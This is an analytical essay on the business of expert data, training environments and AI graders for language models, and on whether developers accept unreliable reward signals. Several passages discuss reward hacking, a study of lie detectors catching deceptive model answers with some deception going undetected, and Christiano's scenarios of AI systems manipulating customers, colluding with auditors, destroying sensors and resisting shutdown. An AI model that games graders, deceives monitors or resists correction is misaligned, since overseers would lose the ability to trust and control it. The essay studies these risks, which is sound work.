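Developers also buy simulated workplaces where agents practise. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had been teaching models to use Salesforce's customer database, Zendesk's support desk and Cerner's health records. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds copies of office software. In *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, Lazarus (2026) compares these copies to flight simulators.

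A single task can take a lot of work. For APEX-SWE, a benchmark that Mercor made with the coding company Cognition, engineers preparing a fault-finding task write 500 to 1,000 lines of ordinary system logs and hide 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them. They also set up chat records, monitoring tools and a reference repair. The agent must find and fix the fault, and tests or a rubric determine whether it succeeded.

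Experts can notice problems that a simple check of the answer would miss. Surge AI, another supplier, built a test of tax work with 50 simulated jobs and 1,789 files. Its paper *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a client called Anna, who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so a long delay could be expensive. The agent did nothing gravely bad, but a good tax adviser would have warned her.

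### From cheap labels to professional work

Early human feedback often needed only student-level knowledge, according to the news site ForkLog, but developers now recruit people from organisations such as NASA. Labelbox, one of the suppliers, says about 20% of its contractors earn more than $90 an hour and nearly 10% earn more than $120. In 2025, ForkLog expected top experts' rates to reach $150 to $250 within eighteen months.

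Scale AI was the best-known company in the earlier business. Weinberg reported in *Scale AI's Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half* that its sales rose to almost $400 million in the first half of 2024, nearly four times the previous figure. Mercor started in 2023 by finding Indian engineers for American start-ups, then recruited more than a thousand engineers for Scale's work with AI developers. After some of these contractors complained about pay and management, Mercor began selling to AI developers directly. Handshake already had a network of students and graduates, and Turing had a network of software engineers. Both companies also moved into training data.

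In 2025 Meta absorbed most of Scale. Several other developers then stopped buying from Scale because they didn't want Meta to see which data they most needed, according to Kourabi and Patel. Developers evidently regard their choice of expert data as a competitive secret. Some Mercor projects have code names, and Mercor doesn't formally tell the contractors who the customer is.

High hourly rates can be misleading about the workforce as a whole. In May 2026 Mercor said it paid more than $14 million a week to over 30,000 active contractors. That averages roughly $470 each, or about six hours' work at the lawyers' rate, which means many contractors must either work only a few hours a week or earn much less per hour than the lawyers.

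### How fast the market is growing

Mercor's half-year figures come from financial documents that The Information saw while the company was seeking investors. They are gross revenue, which includes the roughly two-thirds, about $410 million, that Mercor passes on to contractors. Gross revenue is the better measure here because it is what customers spent, though an investor would want to subtract the contractors' share.

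Other numbers have weaker support. Vinn and Hu (2025), reporting for Reuters, put Surge's 2024 revenue at over $1 billion and Scale's at $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel put Scale's above $1.4 billion. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, puts Surge's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million | Vinn and Hu |
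| Surge AI | 2024 | Over $1 billion | Vinn and Hu |
| Surge AI | 2025 | $1.4 billion | Moreau |
| Mercor | 2025 | About $360 million | Calculated from The Information's figures |
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million | The Information |

Mercor's growth overstates the market's growth, because some of its business probably came from Scale's former customers. Surge and Scale together took in about $1.9 billion in 2024, and Surge and Mercor together took in about $1.8 billion in 2025. Scale must have had some revenue in 2025 too, so the three companies' combined revenue probably rose, but much more slowly than Mercor's.

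Mercor's growth in 2026 was too large to have come only from business that Scale lost. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that its annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at the current pace) passed $2 billion in June, which is more than Scale earned in 2024 on either estimate. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October.

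Mercor's forecasts deserve more scepticism, because a company looking for investors has an incentive to be optimistic. In its fundraising materials, it predicted revenue of nearly $69 billion in 2030, with less than a third coming from foundation-model companies, according to 周. A third would be $23 billion, about 20 times the annual rate at which those companies were spending with Mercor in the first half of 2026.

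In November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody (2026) presents the money as a way to bring the same services to ordinary companies in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Riley notes in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026) that some of it went to employees selling their shares, and that Mercor hasn't said how much. Valuations in this industry are a poor guide to what developers are buying. The company described in The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* had only $30 million in orders.

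### The market for training environments

Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell training environments. A copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, and heard of prices around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack, the office messaging service. Tasks for agents to carry out inside an environment mostly cost $200 to $2,000 each, though complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000.

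A $300,000 copy of Slack with 300 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $600,000 in total. Mechanize, a company that makes environments, estimates that a developer uses about $2,400 of computing per task in training, which would add $720,000.

Estimates of total spending vary widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and expected this to grow three to five times into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $90 million would bring it to only $450 million. Anthropic also builds environments itself, so neither figure covers all its spending on them.

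OpenAI seems to have gone from expecting its spending on training data to fall to expecting it to rise sharply. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes projections, apparently from 2024, in which the cost of training data would fall from $500 million a year to $200 million towards the end of the decade. According to ForkLog, OpenAI planned in 2025 to spend about $1 billion that year on experts and environments, and $8 billion in 2030. The two forecasts may not cover the same things, since training data can include licensed books and news.

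The sums are still small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, about double the 2025 figure, so the planned $1 billion for experts and environments in 2025 was roughly a tenth of that year's research computing budget. A company already spending that much on computing doesn't need much pressure from rivals to buy better tasks to run on it, and might buy them even if it had no rivals.

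### Why better models need harder tasks

Many of the environments that developers buy give only a pass or a fail, but they mostly help to make a model more useful, because failure on these tasks is rarely grave. For example, an agent might miscalculate a company's growth rate or put the wrong column in a spreadsheet. Pass-or-fail scoring therefore doesn't necessarily undermine the claim that developers want finer judgement.

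Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time, because a model learns nothing if all its attempts get the same score. One person suggested discarding a task once the pass rate reached about 70%. By the formula for yes-or-no signals, an attempt provides about 0.17 bits at a pass rate of 2.5%, a full bit at 50%, and hardly any information at 99%.

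A developer can keep getting information from tasks by making them harder, which it can't do with a veto. Someone then has to write problems that the model usually fails and confirm that they can be solved, which takes more expertise every year. This probably best explains why demand for experts has not levelled off, and it would apply even if every task had a perfectly reliable test.

Developers also pay for judgements that such tests cannot provide. Kourabi and Patel report rising spending on photography, music and design. A researcher told Barber and Denain that grading is harder because many programs may pass the same tests although some make better engineering trade-offs. Interviewees thought demand for maths tasks, which are among the easiest to check, might be shrinking. This is fairly good evidence that developers will pay for signals beyond pass or fail. However, interviewees expected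 the fastest growth in office work, which one founder said appeals to developers because it is valuable and quantifiable.

Rivals can buy much the same signals. Surge probably sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai as well as to American ones, according to Kourabi and Patel. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and is looking for customers among Chinese developers. Exclusive use of an environment costs four to five times as much as shared use. The premium is roughly what a seller would lose by turning away three or four other customers, which suggests that sellers expect rivals to want the same product.

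### Do developers pay for accuracy?

This spending doesn't show that the signals are unreliable. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that their most important requirement was resistance to reward hacking. "High reward must mean the task was actually solved," one said. To achieve this, builders check tasks over many rounds and sometimes have a second person attempt a task without seeing the answer.

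They have a financial reason to take this trouble. Suppose a sound task costs $2,000, while a $500 task has an even chance of being broken, which the developer can't discover until it has trained on the task. If training on either one takes $2,400 of computing, the sound task costs $4,400 in total. Each cheap task costs $2,900, but the developer needs two on average to get one that works, for a total of $5,800. The sound task is therefore cheaper overall, even before counting any bad habits the model learns from broken ones.

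This supports Shlegeris's view that developers will repair most flawed signals. But the same calculation gives them a reason to stop before they have fixed everything. The cheap tasks become the better buy once about two-thirds of them work. If 90% work, the cost per working task is about $3,200, so a developer that considered only the money would accept flaws in one task in ten. When Anthropic examined its environments in April 2026, it flagged slightly more than one in ten.

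Developers also pay mainly for accuracy that their customers can check, such as whether an agent really booked the cheapest flat or merely tricked the grader. They have much less reason to pay experts to look for harm that appears years later or falls on someone who isn't a customer. For example, a tax expert might mark an agent down for missing a customer's deadline, because the customer would be furious, but nobody in the transaction represents the tax authority.

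### Training and evaluation

Paying experts to test a finished model is different from paying them to improve one. A developer that used expert judgement only for evaluation would know more about its model's weaknesses but would not train the model on that judgement.

Most of the demand for environments seems to be for training. An employee at one company that makes them estimated that there were 10 to 20 times as many requests for reinforcement learning as for benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. This is one person's impression of one part of the market, and it may not hold for Mercor, whose revenue figures don't separate evaluation from training. Mercor's newer business with ordinary companies starts with custom tests, followed by further training of the model.

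The tasks and rubrics that experts write for a test are also easy to reuse later as training material. Developers can use successful attempts at a task as examples for the next model to imitate. Suppliers often don't know whether their customers plan to use the material for testing or training.

Developers pay outside experts for at least some judgements about safety, as well as for work meant to make models more useful. Lazarus reports that in March 2026 hackers took an estimated four terabytes of data from Mercor, including records of how Anthropic labels safety data. The revenue figures don't show how much of the spending goes to safety, so they can't support the claim that developers are buying usefulness at the expense of safety.

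### How good the expert data is

The founders and researchers whom Barber and Denain interviewed said that finding experts is easier than managing them. One researcher wondered how to make sure that contractors were "not just using LLMs". If a contracted lawyer did so, the developer would be paying for a lawyer's judgement and getting an AI model's. A second reviewer who had asked the same model might not notice its errors. Those errors would also be more consistent than the errors of unaided people, which would make them easier for the model in training to learn.

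Suppliers try to stop contractors from padding their hours by monitoring them. Some of Mercor's hourly projects use software that takes regular screenshots of contractors' screens. Mercor's published policy requires a person to review the screenshots and the circumstances before deducting any hours. Other projects pay for each finished piece of work, which removes the incentive to pad hours but encourages contractors to rush. McAleese and colleagues' contractors missed planted bugs even in long reviews, so rushed work is likely to be worse.

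Pay has caused disputes too. In November 2025 the Musen project, which involved Meta's short videos, ended suddenly. Its chat group had at times held more than 5,000 people. Some contractors said they had earned $21 an hour on it and were then invited to another project at $16. A Mercor spokesperson called the reporting inaccurate, and Foody later said the recruitment materials had described the original project as temporary. People who expect a sudden end or a pay cut have less reason to take care, though the case doesn't show that the data was bad. It does show that large, fairly low-paid projects continue alongside the work for lawyers and doctors.

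Simulated workplaces have faults too. One researcher complained that "everyone" uses AI to write copies of websites, that the copies are buggy, and that many of the environments for sale are useless as a result. An agent that practises on a buggy copy may learn to work around bugs that the real website doesn't have.

Problems like these have not driven many customers away. Foody claimed that every frontier developer had expanded its business with Mercor since the data breach. This seems to conflict with Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026), which reports that the breach cost Mercor its business with Meta. Even so, Mercor's annualised revenue doubled within about four months. Lazarus suggests that developers may be loyal, or may have no other source of experts on this scale. If they have no other source, rising sales are weak evidence about the quality of the data.

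### What spending would count against the pressure argument

Mercor's revenue is a poor test of the pressure argument because it could rise or fall even if the argument is correct. OpenAI is building its own team to manage expert data, partly to avoid paying suppliers' margins, and xAI has hired its own tutors from the start. AI graders could also replace some of the experts, which would be consistent with the argument. A developer's total spending on fine-grained signals, including its own staff and the computing for AI graders, is a more useful measure.

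If total spending on expert feedback levelled off at several competing developers while they still had money to spend and experts could still identify ways to improve their models, that would count strongly against the argument. It would do so particularly if the developers kept paying for checks on grave harm and kept their customers. It would not count against the argument if spending levelled off because experts had nothing useful left to say, since their feedback would no longer offer any advantage. Falling prices could also make the total misleading, since a developer might spend less while buying more judgements.

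The premise about unreliable signals needs a separate test. It would look weaker if developers regularly rejected cheap, noisy judgements that had improved their models in trials and bought only expensive, accurate ones. Purchase records alone couldn't show this, because a developer may also reject a noisy signal that doesn't work. An outsider would also need the trial results, which developers have little reason to publish.

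## Replacing human raters with cheaper AI graders

The cheapest way to get a fine-grained signal is usually to have an AI model produce it. Developers now use AI graders for much of the work they once paid people to do, and many of the experts they still hire write rubrics for the graders to apply. In the pressure argument, this switch is an example of developers accepting worse judgement to save money. But AI judgement may be just as good, in which case the switch is weak evidence about whether developers will train on signals they know to be unreliable.

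### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. People supplied roughly ten written principles and a few examples. A model trained only to be helpful then answered prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for instance, it recommended an app. The researchers had the model criticise each answer according to one of the principles and rewrite it, often several times, then trained a new model on the rewrites.

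In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI grader chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices became training data for a reward model.

Anthropic wanted a less evasive assistant as well as lower costs. Its human raters had been rewarding evasive answers, so an earlier assistant often refused controversial questions and sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of the conversation. Raters preferred the new assistant to versions trained on human harm labels, but their instructions favoured it somewhat by telling them to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

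In this experiment, Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but not for harm. Under coarse oversight, people would instead guard against grave harm while other signals measured quality. The harms in the experiment were mostly visible in the text, so a company wouldn't necessarily hand over checks for subtler disasters. But a harm check clearly doesn't stay in human hands just because it concerns safety.

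### What an AI label costs

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI labels could also replace human judgements of usefulness. They trained small Google models to summarise Reddit posts and hold conversations, using either human labels or labels from a larger Google model. People then compared these models' outputs with those of a model trained only by imitation.

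| People's verdict | Imitation only | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the imitation-only model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the imitation-only model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Reply judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people liked the summaries and helpful replies from the two kinds of training about equally.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 at 2023 prices and a human label $0.67. The human figure came from a labelling service's price list and left out the cost of training raters. The gap is much larger for experts. A fifty-minute review by a lawyer costs $62.50 at $75 an hour, the middle of the range Mercor offered lawyers. That is about a thousand times the cost of the AI label.

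The AI labels were less accurate by one measure. A reward model trained on human labels predicted people's choices between summaries 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for one trained on AI labels. For helpful replies, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because the human labels used for training and testing came from the same source. Still, the language models trained on the two kinds of label were equally good, which supports the premise that a less reliable signal can still be worth using.

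Lee and colleagues also found that the AI labeller agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, while people agreed with one another 73–77% of the time. This comparison favours the AI, because it was tested only on pairs that human raters had judged with confidence. The task was also easy, since almost anyone can judge a short summary of a Reddit post. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommended treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

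### Rubrics and models that grade themselves

AI feedback began with choices between two outputs and later expanded to include rubric scores, which Lambert describes as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer. According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a good rubric gives accuracy more weight than style, penalises common mistakes, and has criteria that a grader can apply one at a time without specialist knowledge. The expertise behind the rubric should ideally come from human experts "or their high-quality proxies". In practice, an AI model can write the rubric as well as apply it.

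*Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) shows how such scores become rewards. The model in training writes eight answers to each prompt, and GPT-5.4 Mini, a small OpenAI model, grades every answer on every criterion. Each main criterion carries a weight of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on how serious a failure would be. If a rubric had one criterion at each weight, an answer that failed only the 0.6 criterion would earn 1.3 out of 1.9, or 68%. Certain mistakes reduce the reward, but never below zero.

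This kind of grading can be cheap. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), using a Google model to grade answers against expert-selected criteria cost about $12 for the whole training run. Based on the batch sizes, the model graded about 12,800 answers, checking about 95,000 criteria in total. At $75 an hour and five minutes per answer, a human grader would have cost $80,000.

Frontier developers in China have described using such methods in their main models. DeepSeek still uses tests and fixed rules where an answer is easy to check. For other tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company dropped the usual reward models, which needed extensive human labelling. The model being trained now grades answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek says this method performs better and needs only a small, varied set of human labels.

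The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 among models trained with explicit written criteria. K2 also compared pairs of its own answers during training. Moonshot kept updating K2's judgement with results from tasks that had checkable answers, to keep it accurate.

Less is public about the American companies. Anthropic's constitutional method and OpenAI's automated code checks show that both have used AI judgements in training, but they don't show how much of either company's training reward now comes from such judgements.

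DeepSeek presents its change as an improvement. If that is right, the company didn't accept a less reliable substitute. However, its claim that the scoring is "highly robust" needs to be tested with outside judges, because a model that grades itself may favour its own phrasing.

### A budget for each action

Developers may use AI graders even when people could grade better, because they can afford only limited human time for each action. Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that the main aim of better oversight is therefore to get more accuracy from that time.

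Suppose a company has $1 million to grade a million actions by its AI agents. That is $1 per action, enough for 48 seconds of the lawyer's time. The company could instead pay for 16,000 fifty-minute reviews and leave 98.4% of the actions ungraded. Or it could have an AI grader label every action for $60,000, at Lee and colleagues' price, and still afford about 15,000 of the fifty-minute reviews. Adding AI grades for every action means only about a thousand fewer expert reviews, so the company has little reason to give up either kind of grading.

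Speed matters as well as price. Shlegeris notes that training works less well when labels arrive late, and the model may have changed considerably by the time an expert finishes a long review.

AI graders that reason at length before scoring use much more computing. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) mentions a method that sends only uncertain cases to a stronger AI judge, up to a fixed limit. A developer short of computing might therefore use a mediocre AI grader even though a better one exists.

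### Nine graders against one person

Suppose a person picks the better of two outputs 90% of the time, and an AI grader does so 75% of the time. Nine AI labels at $0.06 each cost $0.54, still less than one human label. If the nine graders make mistakes independently, the chance that at least five are right is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.75^k × 0.25^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9 ≈ 0.95

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k graders out of nine. The majority vote is right 95% of the time, so nine mediocre graders beat one good person.

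Now suppose that all nine share a blind spot and get the same 15% of cases wrong. Perhaps they all score a fluent answer with a mistaken legal citation above a clumsy one with the right citation. If each is still right 75% of the time overall, the majority will be right in nearly all the remaining cases, so its overall accuracy will be just under 85%. Adding a thousand more graders with the same blind spot would not raise it above 85%. The nine are more accurate than the person only if the blind spot covers less than about 9% of cases.

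Most existing tests of voting combine repeated verdicts from one model. Lee and colleagues had their labeller write 16 explanations for each pair of summaries and averaged its verdicts. Agreement with people fell from 78% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed, perhaps because the randomness made the explanations worse. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement from averaging five verdicts.

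Using different models should help more. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several frontier models score each criterion and keeps the median. It then uses these scores to train a smaller grader, because mid-sized models often struggle with complicated rubrics. The median removes one model's outlying score but keeps any mistake most of the models make. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

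### How reliable are the graders?

How often AI graders agree with people depends heavily on the task. Mercor's 89% figure was for graders with detailed rubrics. RM-Bench tests whether a grader prefers a correct answer to a subtly wrong one, and in its hard category the wrong answer is written in a more elaborate style. The best grader in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) was right 79.2% of the time on average but only 70.7% in the hard category, where guessing would give 50%.

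The same work includes results that are more relevant to training, where a grader usually has to compare many answers at once. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, an earlier DeepSeek grader, chose the more helpful of two answers 80.5% of the time, but scored the best answer above all the others only 62.3% of the time. Its accuracy on harmlessness was lower, at 76.1% and 57.0% respectively, which is a drawback for a developer that wants AI to take over judgements of harm.

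A poor rubric can make an AI grader less accurate than having no rubric. *C2* (2026) found this effect when graders wrote their own rubrics, though good self-written rubrics made them substantially more accurate. *EvoRubric* (2026) uses an AI reviewer to reject medical criteria that reward needless length, irrelevant formatting or agreement with a patient's false belief. Its designers evidently expected AI-written rubrics to contain such criteria.

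Rubrics can also reward confidence. Kimi K2's rubrics discouraged disclaimers and favoured a single decisive answer, which may lead a model to sound more certain than it should. Anthropic had the opposite problem with Mythos Preview, which learned to add too many caveats.

Tests that rely on AI judges may not reveal these faults. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) examines Rubicon-Preview, a model trained on rubric scores. It beat the model it was built from on several open-ended writing tests, especially Arena-Hard, in which an AI model picks the winner. It did worse on two instruction-following tests, in which a program can check, for example, whether an answer kept to a word limit. A developer that looked only at the AI-judged results would have missed this decline. However, the comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival method, and Rubicon's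 training may simply have neglected instructions of this kind.

*Rubricon* (2026) has a related weakness. It trained a model on AI-written rubrics for health questions, then tested it on 500 new questions using rubrics written by experts. The same Google model graded the answers both times. The experts' rubrics would expose bad advice in the AI-written ones, but not a mistake the grader makes whenever it applies a rubric.

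### Making a few expert judgements go further

Ye and Benton measured how much a developer loses by using a weak grader on work with no clear right answer. They used strong Claude models in place of human experts. In one experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores took up to about 100,000 judgements and improved the stories by 39 points and the plans by 18.

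They then replaced the expert with a weaker grader built from the same model they were training. They tried it both as it was and after training it to imitate the expert's written assessments.

| Task | Grader | Share of the full gain | Expert judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Not trained on expert feedback | 8% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Stories | Lightly trained | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
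| Stories | Heavily trained | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Research plans | Not trained on expert feedback | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Research plans | Trained | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Giving the grader better instructions, based on the expert's comments, was cheaper but achieved at most about 35% of the gain. For research plans, the instructions did not improve the grader.

A grader trained on the same number of story assessments, but with only the expert's scores and not the written reasons, became harmful to use in training within 200 steps of every update. A developer may therefore get more from a few judgements with full explanations than from many scores without them.

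If each expert judgement cost $62.50, 100,000 would cost $6.25 million and 10,000 would cost $625,000. A developer facing the same choice as in the research-plan experiment would have good reason to replace nine-tenths of its expert judgements with AI ones, but would lose most of the improvement if it replaced them all. This fits a version of the pressure argument in which developers keep as much expert judgement as pays for itself, and counts against the simplest version, in which they always move to the cheapest grader.

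These experiments covered only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. An AI model standing in for the expert is also easier to imitate than a group of people who disagree. A grader that recovers the full gain in the expert's score also misses whatever the expert misses.

### Sending suspicious answers to trusted reviewers

A developer can also reserve its best reviewers for the answers most likely to mislead a cheap one. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). Their lie detector is a simple classifier, trained on examples marked as truthful or deceptive, that reads a model's internal activity. It sends suspicious answers to a trusted, expensive labeller and the rest to a cheap one that lies can fool. The labels are then used to train a reward model in the usual way.

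The researchers tried this on Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. With a detector set to flag 99% of deceptive answers in the training data, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. Qwen models showed a similar trend. This is encouraging, because larger models could have become better at exploiting the cheap labeller's mistakes. But 14% is still a lot of undetected lying for a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the training data. Reinforcement learning probably pushed the model towards the kinds of lie the detector missed.

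False alarms determine whether the method saves money. When set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same kind of data as the task flagged 0.3% of a Llama model's honest answers. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% of the Llama model's honest answers and 43% to 67% of a Qwen model's. Flagging 0.3% of 100,000 honest answers would lead to 300 unnecessary reviews, which would cost $18,750 at the lawyer's rate. Flagging 14% would cost $875,000, and flagging 43% would cost about $2.7 million. A company facing the larger bills would be tempted to make the detector less sensitive.

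Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a version with no trusted labeller, in which every flagged answer earned a negative reward. It worked about as well when false alarms were rare. A developer trying to save money might therefore stop using trusted labellers even for suspicious cases, and would then have nobody to notice if false alarms became common.

The test was somewhat artificial, because a reader could always identify the lie from the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary monitor reading the text would have done better than their detector. They also left out reasoning models, whose written reasoning gives overseers another way to catch deception.

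### When hurried people are the worse judges

AI graders often replace people who were doing the job badly. The contractors who reviewed ChatGPT's code for McAleese and colleagues missed planted bugs that AI critics found, and Anthropic's raters had rewarded evasive answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, human judges rated replies as harmless more often when they came from the model trained on AI labels than from the one trained on human labels.

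People also have consistent tastes that a model can learn. In Lee and colleagues' study, training on human labels and training on AI labels both made summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters to just over 160. People preferred the AI-trained summaries to the imitation-only ones 71% of the time, but only 59% after the researchers adjusted for length. For the human-trained summaries, the figure fell from 73% to 61%. Length therefore seems to account for roughly half of the apparent improvement over an even split in both cases.

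The model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author. The model trained on AI labels did not do this in those cases, but it sometimes wrote run-on sentences. In a blind comparison of 70 examples, people's scores for the two models did not differ significantly.

Whether replacing human raters with AI graders makes grading worse depends mainly on which raters are replaced. AI graders have matched or beaten ordinary raters on simple tasks, but on harder ones Ye and Benton's weak graders did far worse than a much stronger judge. According to the survey of reasoning models, specialised graders can be more reliable where a general one lacks the necessary knowledge, so the comparison with experts may change. There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer adopting an AI grader after finding it worse than the people it replaced. Developers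 still pay experts large sums, which suggests that they don't regard experts and AI graders as interchangeable.

To compare the grading methods fairly, a developer would train four copies of one model and spend the same amount on grading each. The first would learn from quick human ratings, the second from a smaller number of careful expert reviews, the third from AI grades, and the fourth from AI grades that experts had partly corrected. Different experts, with plenty of time and no knowledge of which copy was which, would then judge the results on new tasks. Some tasks should contain planted faults, and others should have outcomes that became clear only later.

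The experts would need to report grave errors separately from average quality, because a copy could improve on average while making more grave errors. If the AI-graded copy did at least as well on both, the switch to AI graders would not be evidence that developers accept unreliable signals. If it had higher average quality but made more grave errors, and developers knowingly chose it anyway, that would be strong evidence for the pressure argument.

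## Training on business results and other easily measured goals

Experts and AI graders both judge a model's work by reading it. A developer can also reward the model for what happens afterward, without judging the work itself, based on whether a programmer keeps the code, a shopper buys headphones or a user comes back the next day. A company that sells a product already cares about deployment metrics like these.

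Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes where this could lead. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or model his behaviour and search for what will persuade him. Machine learning makes both techniques much more powerful. Neither helps Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because nobody can find that out by trial and error. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between making people feel less uncertain and teaching them something.

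Institutions already pursue goals they can measure more than goals they can't, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap. In the failure scenario he describes, companies would keep raising profits, but eventually mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while, people would notice such problems and improve the measures. As the systems grew more complicated, improving the measures would become too hard for people, and they would leave that to trial and error as well. Countries that slowed down sharply would fall behind economically and militarily. In the comments, though, Christiano said that in his median outcome people avoid catastrophe.

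In 2021 he published a story about a society that is very good at fixing flawed measures. Machines design factories that people no longer understand, so owners judge the factories by their results. One AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter. People fix both problems easily by penalising the adviser heavily for any fraud discovered later and replacing the audited figures with corrected ones. Then they audit the auditors, add cameras and satellites, and train their systems to avoid anything that a sensor might ever record as trouble.

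This works for a long time. Anything that would cause a visible disaster shows up in the forecasts, and the systems avoid it. But machines also build the sensors, and eventually AI systems corrupt or destroy them too quickly for anyone to react. Many people have been frightened for years, but a country that shut down its machines while others kept theirs running would give up any hope of defending itself.

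The people in this story feed the results of an excellent coarse check into every system's reward. As with Cotra's Alex, training then favours whatever the check doesn't catch, and the systems eventually disable the check. Christiano said the story made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected. But he takes its setting seriously, and says in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that the most likely dangerous scenarios involve a world where very few people understand the most important domains.

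### Whether people would correct bad measures

One critic of Christiano's essay thought that people try most new technologies on everything, soon notice where they give silly answers, and stop using them there. George Dantzig, who invented a standard method of mathematical optimisation in the 1940s, did this when he used the method to plan his diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet. Somebody replied that Dantzig could check each diet before he ate anything, whereas an AI system that acts by itself may do harm before anyone notices.

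Tobias Baumann, commenting on the 2019 essay, described these as perennial problems that might get better or worse with advanced AI. Organisations have always chased what they can measure, and Baumann expected a generally intelligent system to be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure too. Christiano answered that machine learning largely means trying many things and doing more of what works, though he agreed that AI need not always be like that.

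Carl Shulman doubted that the damage would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely undo things like Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. Another commenter pointed out that fairly well-aligned systems might also aim at the wrong target when building better-aligned AI, unless people could check their solutions. If people could check them, supervising the systems would have been relatively easy in the first place.

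In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson criticised the essay, drawing on economists' work on delegation. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing agents to manage a kingdom, and suspected that the child would do better as the available agents became more capable. Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* that economists' models of delegation assume somebody can enforce the contract, which institutions might not be able to do against advanced AI. The monarch also depends on adults who can tell when an agent is stealing.

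### How a bad measure could become permanent

Christiano's essay said little about why people couldn't reverse course, so Clarke (2020) tried to explain this in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*. Competition, lobbying by those who profit, and honest disagreement about whether anything is wrong could all delay a fix. The disagreement would be hard to settle because everything easy to measure would be improving. Dependence on AI could then make the change permanent, since a society whose doctors and lawyers were AI systems would probably close most of its medical and law schools. The systems might also resist correction, because switching them off would lower the scores they were pursuing.

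Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe gained by selling land to the British for guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, but together the tribes lost control of the country. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of New Zealand for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. The structure is the same as in the two-developer game, except that the tribes could not later agree to stop and get back what they had lost.

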